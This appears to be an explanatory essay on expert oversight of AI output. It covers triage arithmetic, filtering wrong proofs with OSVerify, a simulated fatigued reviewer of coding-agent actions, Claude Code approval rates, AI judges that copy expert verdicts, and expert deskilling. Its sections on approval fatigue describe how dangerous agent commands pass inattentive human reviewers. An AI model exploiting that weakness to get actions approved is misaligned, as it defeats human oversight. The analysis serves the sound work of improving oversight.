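A single rating for general ability also describes experts poorly. A radiologist may know far less than an AI about most subjects but have a patient's history that the AI lacks. But Kenton and colleagues warn that when a person oversees a far more capable AI, oversight could fail in different ways than it does between two similar models.

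## Which outputs experts should review, and at what cost

The scientists who rated peer reviews for Kim and colleagues spent a combined 9.5 minutes or so on each criticism. Some criticisms had two raters, so the time per judgment was about 7.3 minutes. These figures are rough, because the study also reports an average of about three hours per paper, which implies only five minutes per judgment.

Other kinds of review are much faster or slower. The lung pathologists took a median of 76 seconds per case with AI, so one of them could read 10,000 cases in about five weeks. The First Proof referees spent about a day and a half on each solution, so one referee would need nearly 70 years to review 10,000 solutions.

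When AI produces more than experts can read, triage uses a score or rule to decide which outputs they review and how much review each one gets. MASAI used a risk score this way and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

### How triage can beat full review

Suppose an AI gives 10,000 answers, of which 2% are wrong. An expert takes ten minutes to review each answer, corrects 60% of the wrong ones and introduces errors into 1% of the right ones. A triage score picks out 1,000 answers that include 80% of the wrong answers.

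| | Hours | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 10,000 | 1,667 | 120 | 98 | 22 |
| Review the selected 1,000 | 167 | 96 | about 8 | about 88 |

Triage takes a tenth of the time of full review and yields four times as many additional right answers. At an assumed $100 an hour, each additional right answer costs about $7,600 with full review and $190 with triage.

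This follows from the break-even rule, because at these rates review raises accuracy only if more than about 1.6% of the answers are wrong. The full set's error rate is only slightly above that. After triage, 16% of the selected answers are wrong, compared with only 0.4% of the other 9,000. Reviewing those 9,000 would take 1,500 hours and correct 24 answers, but it would also introduce errors into about 90 that were right.

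The gain depends on how well the score finds errors:

| Share of all errors in the 1,000 reviewed | Repaired | Spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (a random selection) | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 50% | 60 | 9 | 51 |
| 80% | 96 | 8 | 88 |
| 95% | 114 | 8 | 106 |

A score can also become less reliable without anyone noticing, because nobody reads the answers it clears. Experts could check a random sample of them. If they read 300, which takes 50 hours, and find no errors, the error rate among the cleared answers is probably below 1%. That assumes they notice every error, and if they notice only 60%, the limit rises to about 1.7%.

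The repair and spoiling rates might change too, because an expert who knows that one answer in six is wrong will probably be more suspicious than an expert who expects one in 50 to be wrong.

### When a missed error does more harm

The tables count all errors equally. If an uncorrected AI error does w times as much harm as an expert changing a right answer to a wrong one, full review prevents 120w − 98 units of harm and triage prevents 96w − 8. Full review prevents more harm once w exceeds about 3.7.

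A hospital that considers a missed bleed ten times as bad as a false alarm might therefore want experts to read everything. The experts would prevent nearly six units of harm per hour in the first 167 hours, but only 0.1 per hour in the other 1,500. Whether those 1,500 hours are worthwhile depends on what else the experts could do with them.

For a single answer, the expected benefit of review is

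pcL − (1 − p)hS − k

Here p is the chance that the AI is wrong, c the repair rate and h the spoiling rate. L is the loss from an AI error, S the loss from a spoiled answer and k the cost of the review. With the rates above and S set to 1, reviewing an answer with a 1% chance of a very harmful error (L = 50) is worth 0.29 before subtracting the cost of review. Reviewing an answer with a 20% chance of a minor error (L = 1) is worth 0.11. If answers were ranked only by their chance of error, the expert would see the second answer first, even though reviewing it is worth less.

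### Filtering out wrong proofs

In the example, experts read the answers most likely to be wrong and accept the rest. When nearly all the answers are wrong, as with attempts at hard research problems, it makes more sense to discard the likely failures and have experts read what is left. First Proof's penalty for wrong proofs encourages developers to do some of this filtering themselves. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, from October 2026, automates it with OSVerify, the tool that found mistakes in OpenAI's preprints:

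1. An AI model splits a proof into parts and looks for possible errors in the whole proof and in each part.
2. A validator, which can be the same model, considers each possible error 16 times. Each time, it decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or substantial.
3. The proof's score is the largest number of "substantial" votes that any one error receives. OSVerify discards proofs whose scores reach a threshold, and experts read the others.

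The researchers also showed how to limit the share of correct proofs that are discarded. They ran OSVerify on 100 proofs known to be correct and chose a threshold that would discard at most one of them. If the true discard rate were above 5%, the chance of losing so few would be less than 4%. The guarantee applies only if new proofs resemble those 100, and it does not limit how many incorrect proofs reach the experts.

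The researchers then tested this threshold on other problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. OSVerify discarded 45 of 58 wrong proofs (78%) and 2 of 50 right ones (4%). The same model did far worse when it voted 16 times on each proof as a whole. It had rejected at least two of the 100 right proofs in all 16 votes, so no threshold could meet the 5% limit and still discard anything. Judging one specific objection seems much easier for a model than judging a whole proof.

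The saving for experts depends on p, the share of proofs that are right. If the filter discards a share t of the wrong proofs and a share f of the right ones, the number of proofs an expert reads for each right one found is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − t) / [p(1 − f)]

If 5% of proofs are right, an expert without a filter reads 20 on average to find each right one. With a filter that performs at the Putnam rates, the expert reads 5.4. On the harder First Proof problems, where the best version of the filter discarded 62% of wrong proofs, the expert reads between eight and nine. At a day and a half per proof, the First Proof rates would cut the work for each right proof from 30 days to about 13. This probably overstates the savings a little, because the researchers chose the filter's threshold using the same proofs they scored.

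The project also found mistakes by human experts. Mathematicians had labelled 42 solutions in another benchmark as right at every step. Re-examination showed that five were wrong, including one that relied on a theorem that does not exist.

### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

The calculations so far assume that an expert's thousandth review is as good as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption for a person who approves the actions of a coding agent, an AI system that runs commands and edits files. An automated guard gives each action a risk score, allows those with low scores and asks the reviewer about the others. Turan simulated the reviewers and chose the fatigue curve, so no real person's attention was measured. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

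max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where n is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 requests, 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this to 125 actions, 83 of which needed approval or blocking.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed when reviewing everything |
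|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything is worse because routine requests use up attention that the reviewer needs for dangerous ones. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about people. Even the best policy sends most actions to the reviewer, because the guard is poor at recognising the dangerous ones.

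The simulated reviewer also never rests or shares the work. If five reviewers, each with a capacity of 25, divided the 125 requests equally, none of them would tire, and by the same formula they would catch every dangerous action. The model is therefore a better argument for limiting each person's workload than for reviewing fewer actions.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask users for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes the pattern to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

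But a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 3% deserved refusal. If only 1% were dangerous, a careless reviewer could still approve about 97% by refusing a tenth of the dangerous requests and about 3% of the harmless ones. Anthropic notes that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. To tell careful reviewers from careless ones, researchers need to know which requests were dangerous.

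Anthropic ran such a test, according to the website Hyrax. Human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is much stronger evidence of poor review than the approval rate, although Anthropic has a commercial interest in replacing manual approval.

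Fatigue could explain the decline, but it cannot be the main problem if the testers missed more than 80% of dangerous commands at the start. They may not have understood the commands, or may have expected them to be safe. Shorter sessions would help only a little.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve individual commands by reflex. That may be right, but people also have more reasons to reject a plan than a command, such as preferring another approach. Even so, asking a person to approve a plan probably uses their attention better than asking about each of the 50 commands that carry it out.

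Experienced users give Claude Code more freedom. In an Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The share was above 40% for users with at least 750 sessions, according to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki. But users also interrupt the agent more often as they gain experience, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. Some experienced users may be watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong, which could be better oversight than approving every step.

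### AI judges that copy expert verdicts

An AI judge can cheaply apply an expert's standards to every output. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared AI and human grades for proofs of olympiad problems. The best AI judges matched the human pass/fail decision on 84–88% of proofs. A judge that failed every proof would have matched it on 66% of the full set of 1,000.

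Grading proofs with GPT-OSS-120B, a model that anyone can download, cost $0.0016 per proof, or $16 per 10,000. Claude Opus 4.7 cost $0.16 per proof and agreed with the human graders about as often.

Requiring all three cheap judges to pass a proof, instead of a majority, led to fewer wrong passes but more wrong fails, measured against human grades. When all three had to pass a proof, human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that passed, and the judges failed 22% of the proofs that humans had passed. With a majority vote, those figures were about a quarter and 9%. All the judges also had a correct solution to compare with, as some First Proof referees did.

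Grayzel's judges followed written instructions and had no training on the experts' grades. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, fitted judges to expert verdicts more closely. They interviewed experts about AI answers to questions on the news and turned the experts' reasoning into written standards. Other experts labelled answers by those standards, and the researchers adjusted the AI judge until it reproduced the labels as well as it could. They then tested it on new answers:

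| Question | Agreement between two experts (alpha) | Judge's match with expert consensus (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| What type of source does the answer cite? | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Is the source state-controlled? | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Is the answer politically neutral? | 0.72 | 0.86 |

The two columns are not directly comparable because alpha corrects for chance, as kappa does, while F1 combines precision and recall, as the score for treatment plans does.

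Goldfarb and colleagues also had coding agents build two judges without the experts' standards. The expert-guided judge agreed much more closely with the experts on which sources were bad, with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the other two. But the experts' categories defined what counted as a bad source, and the other two judges had to guess. Forum AI, the company behind the work, builds expert-guided judges and benefits from the comparison.

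The more serious objection is that a judge can copy experts perfectly and still be wrong. A judge that perfectly copied the web-page specialists' majority vote would have an F1 of 1 against their consensus but pick the winning page only about half the time. A judge fitted to one psychiatrist would fail replies that a judge fitted to another would pass. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that consensus is not the same as truth and that a different panel might have set different targets. In their project, a senior expert settled disagreements, so the judge learned a single answer even where experts could reasonably disagree.

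High agreement can also hide a judge's failure to recognise errors. Kim and colleagues tested whether AI could take over their scientists' work. Claude Opus 4.7 matched the scientists' verdicts on whether a criticism was correct 87.9% of the time, and two scientists matched each other 85.8% of the time. However, the scientists called most criticisms correct, and their agreement rate and kappa imply that a judge that called every criticism correct would have matched them about 89% of the time. Planted errors would better test whether a judge can recognise mistakes.

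### Whether experts lose skill

Experts may become worse at catching AI mistakes if they practise less on their own. The clearest evidence in Sánchez's review comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI afterwards.

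Sánchez treats this as a signal rather than proof because it comes from one before-and-after study, and the patients or the doctors' workload might have changed at the same time. A trial that randomly assigned some doctors to keep working without AI would give stronger evidence.

Even if the loss is real, patients may benefit overall while the AI is running. AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% in a randomized trial of 685 patients, and from 20.3% to 29.1% in another of 1,058. The loss would matter when the software is unavailable, and perhaps when it misses something. The before-and-after study did not measure how often doctors found adenomas that the AI had missed, so the loss's effect on this repair rate is unknown.

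Triage could either reduce or worsen experts' loss of skill, since they would see fewer cases but harder ones. Regular work without AI might preserve their skills, but colonoscopists would then miss some adenomas they would have found with it. Radiologists and pathologists can practise on stored images with known diagnoses instead. If some of those images came with wrong AI answers and others with right ones, the same sessions would also measure how often experts correct the AI's wrong answers and how often they replace its right answers with wrong ones.
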